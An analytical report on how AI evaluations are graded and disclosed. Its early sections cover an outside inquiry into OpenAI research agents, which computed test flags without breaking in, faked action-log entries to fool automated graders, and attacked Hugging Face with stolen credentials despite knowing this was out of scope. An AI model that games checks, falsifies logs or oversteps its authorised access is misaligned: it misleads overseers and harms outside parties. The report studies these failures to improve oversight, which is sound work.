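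Even if the panel had found no cases in the sample, the interval would still have allowed for about 370 missed cases. A larger sample would narrow the interval considerably. If the panel read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 cases, the estimate would still be 199, with an interval of roughly 120 to 310. All these figures hold only if the panel recognises misconduct when it reads a transcript, and that depends on what the case file contains.

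### What the case file leaves out

| Case file | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Cheating, or harm done on the way to the answer |
| Full action log | The reason for an action; steps that are missing from the log or faked in it |
| The model's written reasoning | Motives that the model didn't write down |
| A summary by another model | Anything the second model omitted, misread or excused |

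ExploitGym grades agents by their final answer. An agent passes a task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. The agents worked out how to calculate flags without breaking in. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject calculated flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so these flags would have passed.

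This also raises doubt about earlier scores. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended method, yet only 22% of the tasks have never been passed by any model. Either the estimate is too high, or models have passed some tasks by an unintended method.

A full action log would expose this kind of cheating, as long as the log is accurate. The agents developed ways to fake entries, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one that had run, or output that the command had not produced. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests of the method. They can't rule out more skilful ones, which would have been harder to notice.

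Even an accurate log contains little evidence of motive, but the agents' written reasoning can help. From the log alone, a grader might suppose that the agents had mistaken the attack on Hugging Face for part of the test. But one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, and that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Many others wrote that they knew the attack was out of bounds. However, the reasoning is often terse, and the investigators were unsure what some of it meant.

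When graders see summaries instead of transcripts, their findings also depend on the summariser's judgement. One agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol summarise the transcript, but its summary did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When they asked for a second review, the model wrote that the first summary may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A grader who saw only these accounts would have judged a much milder event than the one in the transcript.

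Measuring the effect of the case file properly would require the same graders to judge the same cases with different material. The comparison of telephone and video recordings in the REVASCAT stroke trial came fairly close to this. METR's inquiry was less controlled, but the same three people examined one incident with three successive sets of records.

### Three visits to OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as whether the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Six days is still short by the standards of METR itself, which had published a proposal for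 such investigations on July 28 and, according to The Decoder, acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

OpenAI supplied two main kinds of record. One was a copy of the "message board", a part of OpenAI's software store where agents that were supposed to work in isolation had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI expanded this set during the first visit and again for the third.

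| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Sampled messages traced to an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Search for signs of the intrusion | – |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The same set | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Added all test runs that mentioned the message board | 99 of 100 on any subject |

The last column comes from a test of whether the transcripts were complete. The message board was a second record of the same events, so the investigators could pick messages from it at random and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. A complete set would include a transcript for every message's author.

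On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages they picked concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced only 3 of those to their authors. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched harder and traced 6 of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them, which suggested a true share of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. So the transcripts OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack contained less than a third of the agents' activity in it.

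This became known because the investigators insisted on reporting the limits of their data. On August 3 they had asked for a much broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if they could explain what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because assembling all the records would have taken much longer. The investigators' next draft warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then ran its larger test and invited them back to study a fuller set of records.

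In the final set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an author. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true figure as low as 94.6%. They estimate that they could read only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts broke off early and automatic resets had wiped parts of others.

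The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the message board, because both the messages and most of the transcripts were chosen through the board. The investigators scanned their transcripts for other channels and found several, which they think carried a small minority of the communication.

Wijk and colleagues note in both the Redwood and METR copies of their report that they saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI rebuilt the software store. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that period. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so agents might already have altered or deleted messages. The investigators consider this unlikely but had no transcripts from those last days to check.

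### How the findings changed

The faked log entries are the clearest example of a finding that came late. On the first visit, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol scan between 10 and 30 transcripts for deception. If 7% of transcripts contained fakes, a random sample of 10 would have had an almost even chance of containing none. On the second visit they scanned all 285, but for attempts to deceive *humans*, whereas the agents were faking entries to fool an automated grader. They learned how common the fakes were only on the third visit, when they followed up an earlier scan and added one for tampering. Having more cases probably helped, but so did changing what they scanned for.

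They also took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, for a stage of some joint project at first. They learned from the fuller transcripts that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but by the end they could describe who had assigned work to whom.

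Some of this improvement came from the investigators having more time, faster access to the model and better prompts. But connecting a message to its author and readers was impossible when most of their transcripts were missing.

### Who read the transcripts

AI models did most of the reading. Transcripts were often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified what it found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators also read many of the messages themselves, as well as passages from many transcripts. The model had usually picked these passages, but some were random and OpenAI's researchers suggested others.

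They ran twelve scans across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. They admit they did not have time to read much of the analysis for some scans, including those on team structures and on evading security checks.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of grader, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had restricted access to and the investigators could not question. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worried that its accounts were too charitable or made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. It also made plain mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data while preparing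 a chart and once inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. The finding that agents faked log entries is fairly secure, because a person can read the passages and see the fakes. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is less secure, because it depends on nearly complete transcripts, accurate logs and a reader that would have noticed such attempts. Wijk and colleagues say that their scans can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few. Percentages fall somewhere in between. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier scans with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

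The published report gives readers less evidence than the investigators had. OpenAI stated that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. A private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained the research model and how often the resets occurred. The investigators state on the front page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, but readers can't check this.

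### OpenAI's account of the same events

The accounts that METR, Redwood and OpenAI published on August 26 came from two inquiries. Redwood's report is the same as its joint report with METR. OpenAI's report is separate but not entirely independent, because OpenAI (2026) had announced on July 29 that the outside assessment would inform it. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

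OpenAI had access to far more material. It reviewed reasoning and outputs from millions of runs, many of them from training, which the other inquiry could not examine. Its report covers events from the agents' first unexpected use of the software store in the spring to the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

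However, OpenAI says much less about how it selected and graded those runs. It credits its "latest research techniques" without giving their error rates. One chart shows that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common over "some part of training" in one of the training runs behind the research model. A reader can't tell whether the rest of that run, or the other runs, would show the same trend. METR and Redwood's smaller collection is easier to assess because they published the search terms, the sizes of the sets and the results of the completeness test.

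The two reports agree that the agents mostly tried to fool automated graders and seldom tried to deceive people. Some of this agreement may come from the reports' shared records. Both inquiries also relied heavily on automated review of the models' reasoning.

OpenAI describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Because the motives overlap so much, the disagreement may be mostly one of emphasis. The investigators also had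 no time to check the labels carefully.

The other difference matters more for anyone who relies on these records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the transcripts it gave to the outside investigators contained faked entries. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI means only that no agent managed to rewrite its past entries. The investigators didn't see that happen either. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing a few of the 96 affected transcripts beside the logs its monitors received for the same runs.

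## What should an evaluation report say about its graders and their inputs?

The investigators who visited OpenAI chose to disclose the limits of their transcripts, but readers can't count on every evaluator to do the same. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have published several guides to what an evaluation report should contain. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for chemical and biological tests of AI models, is the most detailed on grading.

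### STREAM's origins and scoring

STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark might test whether a model can solve laboratory problems that would delay someone trying to make a biological weapon. The first version of STREAM, from August 2025, has 28 criteria.

The three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist by one member of the team, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the merged draft. Five people also scored two model reports using a near-final version, to check that different reviewers would usually give the same scores, and the team then clarified the wording. McCaslin and colleagues don't report how closely the five agreed, even though their standard requires others to report agreement figures. Four of the eight authors worked at METR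 or SecureBio, which both test AI models, so they knew the practical problems but also had an interest in rules acceptable to evaluators.

Each criterion is worth one point. A report earns half a point if it gives all the minimum information, and the full point if it also gives all or most of the details for full credit. Those details don't count if any of the minimum is missing, so a report that gives the number of graders and how the evaluator found them, but not their qualifications, gets nothing. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a pointer to a published paper earns no credit.

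Eight of the criteria concern the questions, the rubric and the graders.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Number the model answered | If they came from a longer test, its length and how the evaluator chose the subset |
| Origin of the rubric or answer key | How its writers developed it, with their qualifications and affiliation (for an unmodified public benchmark, its name and its designers' affiliation) | Whether anyone checked its quality, and how |
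| Human graders | Specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Human grading process | Content of the instructions and rubric; whether grading was blinded | Number of independent graders per item; how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, or a statement that none suits the test and a description of the disagreements |
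| Auto-grader | Base model | Any fine-tuning or other modification |
| Automated grading process | Rubric, instructions and basis for judging answers | An example prompt, redacted if necessary; whether the model graded each answer more than once, and how the evaluator combined the scores |
| Validation of the auto-grader | Whether the evaluator compared it with human experts, another auto-grader or nothing; qualifications and number of any experts | An agreement statistic and whether the comparison covered the whole test; if there was no comparison, a brief explanation |

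The origin of the rubric matters because a mistake in it can affect every verdict. McCaslin and colleagues mention rubrics so rigid that they reject a correct answer given in different units. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such a rubric makes a capable model look harmless. In Anthropic's test of harmful responses, strict grading instead raised the reported harm. A reader needs to see the rubric, or a fair description of it, before deciding whether "strict" grading was cautious. If the developer and an outside group built the benchmark together, STREAM also requires the report to state what the developer did.

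The criterion on blinding is less detailed. It requires a report to state whether grading was blinded, but not which facts the evaluator withheld. The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues supply for this criterion goes further, stating that graders don't know whether a model or a person wrote each answer. In the same sample, three graders differ on 23% of questions, discuss them, and drop the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. Suppose a test for harmful answers dropped 7 of every 100 responses this way, and 10 of the remaining 93 were harmful. The reported rate would be 10.8%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 17%, depending on how many of the seven dropped responses were harmful.

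STREAM accepts several statistics for agreement, and they measure different things. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but can handle more than two graders. A Spearman correlation only compares the order in which two graders rank the answers. If an expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and an auto-grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, even though the auto-grader scores every answer 2 points higher. The specimen for validating an auto-grader reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.8, which doesn't measure this kind of bias. Counts of missed harms and false alarms would show it, but STREAM doesn't require them.

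The example prompt is useful because its slots for the question, the model's response and a "gold standard" answer show readers everything the auto-grader sees. The minimum requirements include human graders' instructions and rubric, but a report can get full credit without saying whether those graders saw the model's reasoning, its actions or only its final answer.

The rule on subsets has a similar gap. It covers which questions the model was asked, because picking unusually hard ones lowers the score, but not which of the model's answers went to the graders. An evaluator could have people grade only the answers that an auto-grader had flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, report truthfully that the model answered every question, and earn full credit for that criterion.

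### What the other guides add

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the evaluator. They drew on 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts to decide what context readers need. An audit card describes the evaluators' expertise and background, how they were chosen, who paid them and on what terms, and any conflicts of interest or non-disclosure agreements. One concern is "opinion shopping", where a company looks for an evaluator likely to approve of its product.

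The card also covers the evaluators' time, money, computing power and access to the model. Access limits what graders can see, since an evaluator who receives only final answers can't pass on the model's reasoning. Staufer and colleagues refer readers to more specialised guides for the details of each method, which would include grading.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter document, because developers who release models quickly may not have time to write long ones and many readers can't follow them. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with its metric, prompting method and score. A revised version adds the name of any outside evaluator, a link to its report, and a procedure for challenging the developer's claims. The paper recognises that nobody can repeat a human evaluation without the criteria and the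 instructions to evaluators, but the card has no field for either.

Their sample card for the open model OLMo-2 gives a safety score of 80.6, combined from six datasets, and lists the metric as "N.A". The card is so brief that a reader can't tell what the score measures, or who or what decided which answers were safe.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED Canada, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It covers the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, the rubric given to human graders, and how much people checked automated verdicts. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. The amount of detail should depend on how much harm the system could do.

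ISED Canada also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but these do not replace information about the grader. The usual intervals account for chance in which responses were sampled and assume that every verdict is correct. In the earlier example, an auto-grader flagged 65 of 1,000 responses when only 20 were harmful. The usual 95% interval around the reported 6.5% runs from about 5.1% to 8.2%, far above the true rate of 2%.

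The newest guide is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators who use an auto-grader check it against human judgements on a representative sample, use the same graders and rubric for every model they compare, and document any changes to the rubric. It also recommends that they keep the questions they use to tune a test separate from those they use for the final result.

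The network suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of automated ones:

corrected rate = auto-grader's rate on all responses + (human rate − auto-grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose an auto-grader flags 6.1% of 10,000 responses as harmful. People then grade a random 1,000 of the 10,000 and find 2% harmful, while the auto-grader flagged 6.5% of the same sample. The corrected rate is 6.1% + (2% − 6.5%) = 1.6%. This correction depends on the sample being representative, so readers need to know that it was drawn at random.

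This guidance does not cover AI agents, tests that need expert assessment, or attempts to get past a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. Anthropic's 94.67% figure seems to fall outside its scope. Evaluators should also keep full logs of the auto-grader's work, though that does not amount to publishing them.

The table compares what each guide requires or recommends.

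| Guide | Grader identity | Payment | Case selection | Case file | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, for people and models | In a specimen text only | Test questions only | Rubric; example prompt for auto-graders | Yes, with a statistic |
| Audit Cards | The evaluator's expertise and background | The evaluator's pay and funding | Left to other guides | The evaluator's access; the rest left to other guides | Left to other guides |
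| EvalCards | Name of an outside evaluator | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| ISED Canada | Version of a model used as judge | Conflicts of interest | Description of the test questions | Judge's prompt or human graders' rubric | Extent of human checks |
| International Network | Scoring set-up, kept on record | No | How the evaluator divided the questions; a representative sample for checking | Logs, kept on record | Check against people; statistic optional |

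Only Audit Cards includes payment as a firm item, and that item concerns the evaluator. It covers graders who are the evaluator's own staff, but not contractors. The guides are weakest on case selection. Several deal with the choice of questions, but an evaluator could follow the detailed rules in any of them without disclosing how answers were selected for human grading. The clinical evidence suggests this is the more serious omission.

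### A specimen disclosure

In a few paragraphs, an evaluator could meet the strictest requirement in each column and fill the gaps. The company, test and numbers here are invented.

> The company put 400 chemistry questions to the model, drawn at random from a private set of 1,000, and graded all 400 answers. Two toxicologists on its staff wrote the rubric, and a university toxicologist who took no part in the grading checked it. The auto-grader was [name and version], unmodified, from the same company as the model under test. It received each question, the full answer and the rubric, but no record of the model's reasoning. The appendix contains the prompt, with two hazardous examples removed. The auto-grader graded each answer three times, and the majority verdict counted. It marked 52 answers (13%) as harmful. Two outside toxicologists with doctorates independently graded a random 200 of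 the 400 answers, after two hours of training. The company recruited them through a professional society and paid them $150 an hour, regardless of their verdicts. They work at universities and have no other ties to the company. They saw the same material as the auto-grader, but not its verdicts or the model's name. They agreed on 190 answers (kappa 0.73), and a third toxicologist, recruited and paid in the same way, decided the other 10. The panel found 20 harmful answers. The auto-grader marked 16 of these as harmful and wrongly marked 9 others (kappa 0.68). Corrected for these errors, the estimated share of harmful answers is 10.5%.

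Readers can check the last figure using the sample, in which the panel rated 10% of answers harmful and the auto-grader rated 12.5% harmful. The corrected rate is 13% + (10% − 12.5%) = 10.5%. Readers can also use the counts to calculate a 95% interval, which is about 8% to 13% for these 400 answers, allowing for grading errors alone.

The specimen also gives critics grounds to question the grading, because it shows that the auto-grader and the tested model come from the same company, that this company pays the panel, and that nobody looked at the model's reasoning. A critic might reasonably ask for the grading to be repeated with another company's auto-grader. But nothing in the specimen would help anyone make a poison or help a developer train a model to pass the evaluation.

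### Reasons to withhold, and the usual answers

Some details of grading need to be kept confidential. The rubric for a question about a nerve agent may contain the correct answer, and a case file with a successful response could amount to instructions for making one. ISED Canada adds that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show the public how to do the same.

Redaction deals with much of this. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question about modifying a pathogen with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. The redacted question still gives the approximate length of the missing passages and its difficulty ranking, the 54th percentile. A reader can judge what sort of answer the graders had to assess without learning how to produce one.

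Leaked test items are harder to handle. If questions and answers become public, developers may train later models on them, even by accident, and those models will then score well without having the underlying skill. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help to reveal a leak. Developers see only overall results, not solutions or scoring information, so they can't optimise a model for particular tasks. Publishing a detailed rubric would conflict with these precautions because a rubric shows how to pass, but a report can still include the graders' qualifications and error counts.

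Graders may also want privacy, especially if they are known to understand biological weapons. STREAM lets a report leave out anything likely to identify them, and Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymous or combined descriptions of evaluators' backgrounds. This is harder in a small field, where "a virologist at a named institute" might describe only one or two people. Individual judgements can still be published without names, as OpenAI did when it released HealthBench verdicts under anonymous physician codes.

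Trade secrets are a reason to withhold the details of a specially trained auto-grader or a private test, but they are also an easy excuse. SecureBio, which follows the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators, lets developers identify confidential business information before publication but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, which takes almost no effort and helps readers who would otherwise have to guess what was redacted.

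STREAM tries to limit its requirements to facts a careful evaluator would already have, and reports that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Doing the work costs more than reporting it. In one of STREAM's specimens, three experts each regrade 192 responses to check an auto-grader. At eight minutes per response and $200 an hour, figures from two of its other specimens, this would take about 77 hours in total and cost around $15,000. A small evaluator might struggle to pay that, but one that has paid can report the result in a sentence.

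### Different details for different readers

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological safety tests. It reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies. The public tier includes the research question, general methods, the profile of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Only trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, would see detailed methods and fully specified threats. Private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses would stay with those responsible for dealing with the risk, at least until they fixed the weakness or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

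The brief doesn't say where information about graders belongs. Its reasoning about participants, whose expertise helps readers judge a study's validity, applies equally well to graders, so their qualifications should be public. A detailed rubric for a dangerous task would go in the second or third tier. (ISED Canada recommends a similar division between the public, trusted bodies and developers.)

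For several kinds of information, the tier can depend on the result. An evaluator that normally publishes how it analysed the answers might withhold this if the analysis points to a weakness that people could exploit. That may be sensible, but readers can't tell whether the methods were withheld because the result was alarming or because the methods were poor.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because if the claim is true, the model's answers should contain little that is hazardous. The argument is even stronger for openness about grading. A claim of inability depends on the graders not having missed dangerous answers, so readers most need to know what share of such answers the graders catch, and publishing that figure reveals nothing hazardous.

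### Can attestation replace disclosure?

STREAM also lets evaluators leave out sensitive details without losing points. The report must confirm that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received the details. That party must also provide an attestation, which is a public statement about material that readers can't see.

The value of an outside party's statement depends on what that party did. Suppose a company can't publish the rubric for its nerve-agent test. An institute might state only that it received the rubric, or that it read the rubric and found it suitable. Or it might draw 100 answers at random, grade them without seeing the original verdicts, and report that it agreed with every one.

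Only the last statement puts a limit on the error rate. Finding no wrong verdicts in a random 100 makes an error rate above roughly 3% unlikely, at the usual 95% level, because the chance of finding none at that rate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the institute had checked only 20 answers, the limit would be about 14%. Neither limit would hold if the company had picked the answers. STREAM requires the attestation to be relevant to the missing information but doesn't set a standard for the checking behind it, so a brief assurance might qualify.

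An attestation therefore needs the same disclosures as the original grading: who the outside party is, who paid it, how it chose the cases and what it saw. METR and Redwood's investigators gave a kind of attestation when they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important from their report. Their statement is more persuasive because they also published how they had tested their records for gaps.

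Even a thorough attestation covers only the questions the outside party thought to ask. Borgohain and Mariathas could trace the sources of disagreement in HealthBench because OpenAI had released the separate verdicts. An institute's assurance that the physicians were well qualified would not have led anyone to these findings. Readers also need the error counts, not just an assurance, to recalculate a rate or compare two graders.

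Attestation is a reasonable substitute for publishing a dangerous rubric or a transcript that contains hazardous chemistry. The number of graders, who employed them, and how often they agreed are safe to publish, so a company that offers an attestation instead of these facts should have to explain why.

### Do checklists invite superficial compliance?

Dhar and colleagues worry about "compliance washing", where a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete or selectively positive information. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. Clinical trials provide some evidence for the concern. Many reports of blood-clot trials called the adjudication committee "independent or blinded", but few explained how it reached decisions.

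McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Under STREAM, a report that mentions only "expert graders" earns nothing, because it has to name their field or qualification. Specific questions work well for facts about people, but less well elsewhere. A report can earn half a point for stating that "agreement between graders was high", although another evaluator might call the same level of agreement "poor". It can also earn full credit for validation by briefly explaining why there was none. Staufer and colleagues used a similar rule when they scored existing reports. A team would get the top mark for review if it said nobody had reviewed its work and justified this.

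Those rules are defensible because it is important for readers to know if nobody checked the auto-grader, and a penalty for admitting it would encourage silence. But the total score can be misleading. For a test with open-ended answers, human graders and a human comparison group, 23 of the 28 criteria apply. A report that said nothing about its graders, their process or their agreement could still earn 20 of the 23 points, or 87%. McCaslin and colleagues don't accept such a report as adequate, because they require full marks on every criterion, but a score of 87% could make it look adequate to readers.

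It isn't yet clear how developers will behave under such a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) can't show this, because the three reports it compared with STREAM came out before STREAM did. Software could reduce the work of checking. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool whose developers applied it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting. But a program can probably spot an empty field more easily than a meaningless entry.

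Evaluators would find it harder to give empty answers if they had to report numbers instead of descriptions. Anyone who obtains the graded answers can check a claim like "The auto-grader caught 16 of 20 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9 others", whereas "The auto-grader performed well" is so vague that it can hardly be false. As Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders will often be unable to verify what an evaluator discloses, and other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action to deter fraud. Both are easier when a report contains specific, testable claims.

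## What do AI developers' reports say in practice?

The most detailed study of how much developers disclose is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used the STREAM checklist to score the chemical and biological benchmarks in the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so they show what the companies published without its guidance.

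Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully, and met none of the other seven. This pooled result is fairly favourable because it takes the best score for each criterion from any test in any report. No single report matched it, and individual tests did much worse.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (fixing laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
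| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-knowledge test (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, and this reveals something about the grading. STREAM has three criteria for human graders and three for auto-graders. Neither set applies to a multiple-choice test, where a program can compare the model's choice with an answer key. Of the other 22 criteria, three apply only if the evaluator compared the model with people, and two only if it didn't. A multiple-choice test with no human comparison therefore has 19 applicable criteria, which is the total for the two Gemini tests. (By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA should have a higher total than a multiple-choice test like LAB-Bench, so the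 paper may have swapped the 20 and the 23.)

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also lists Gemini's scored biology and chemistry tests as multiple choice. It adds in its evidence sheet that domain experts led a separate assessment with open-ended questions. Gemini's published scores thus involved almost no judgement about individual answers. The experts' assessment did depend on judgement, but it isn't among the benchmarks that Reed and colleagues scored.

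Reed and colleagues chart their score for each criterion and explain the scores in accompanying files. Their written discussion focuses on gaps other than missing information about graders. They highlight three of the seven criteria that no report met: a sample question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's best performance, and a statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

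Without a sample question, readers also don't know what the grader had to decide. Deloitte, a consulting firm, supplied a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons for an evaluation in Anthropic's report. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed technical account. If the questions had equal weight, each wrong verdict would change the score by about three percentage points.

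### Two scores that needed more explanation

The rule for what counts as a correct answer can change the result, even when no human or model does the grading. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a single-choice version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. SecureBio's recommended version, published later, requires the model to identify every correct statement. Under that rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

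Reed and colleagues suggest that models may already have scored about as high as they could on the easier version, hiding a real improvement. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the answer format may not explain all of the change. Still, a reader of the o3 report alone would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. OpenAI disclosed the single-choice format but did not explain how it could affect the comparison, although it gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA.

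Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether its skills were worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favours the model.

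The companies could fill some of these gaps by copying each other. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and the other two gave human scores, but none gave both.

### Who scored the reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti are among STREAM's eight authors. They know what each criterion is meant to cover, which probably made their scoring more consistent, but they have an interest in showing that their standard is useful. Two of them independently assessed most of the evaluations against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one first assessed the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then met to discuss the scores and settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote.

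The analysts also sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. This is a sensible way to catch details the analysts overlooked, but it may also push scores upward, since a company has more reason to challenge a low score than a generous one.

Reed and colleagues meet most of STREAM's requirements for human graders by disclosing how many there were, where they worked, what they read and how they resolved disputes. They don't give an agreement statistic, though they could have calculated one from the two analysts' separate scores. It would have been useful, because they concede that applying the criteria involved "some subjective judgement" and that reasonable people could disagree with some of the results.

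The choice of reports matters more than the choice of scorers. The team included only companies that had voluntarily committed to chemical and biological testing and had published enough for STREAM to be relevant. It took one report per company, and these were among the most detailed available. The Future of Life Institute found much less elsewhere. In the evidence for the previous edition of its company ratings, it recorded some biological or chemical testing at five of eight companies, but found no details of the methods for one of them, Meta. The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had described no such testing.

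### What two 2026 reports disclose about harmful requests

Those three reports are well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Reports on two models released in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, give some idea of current practice, though two reports from leading companies can't represent the industry. Both reports cover responses to harmful requests, the kind of test that produced Anthropic's 94.67% figure for Fable 5.1.

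OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusually clear about how OpenAI chose its test cases. The main set of harmful requests consists of conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data" (real use of OpenAI's products). OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so it warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. The score is the share of cases where the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies, measured without the live product's extra safeguards.

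A reader can tell from this that Astra's score isn't comparable with Anthropic's 94.67%, because Anthropic's requests cover a range of policy areas, whereas OpenAI looked for conversations that had already caused trouble. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across its own system cards, because its policies, graders and data change. It doesn't say alongside these scores who or what the graders are.

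Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. If Anthropic counted detailed advice on safer injection as harmful, as it did for Fable 5.1, the decline could mean that the new model gives more safety advice to people who use drugs or more help to people who make them. A few graded examples would help readers tell which explanation is right.

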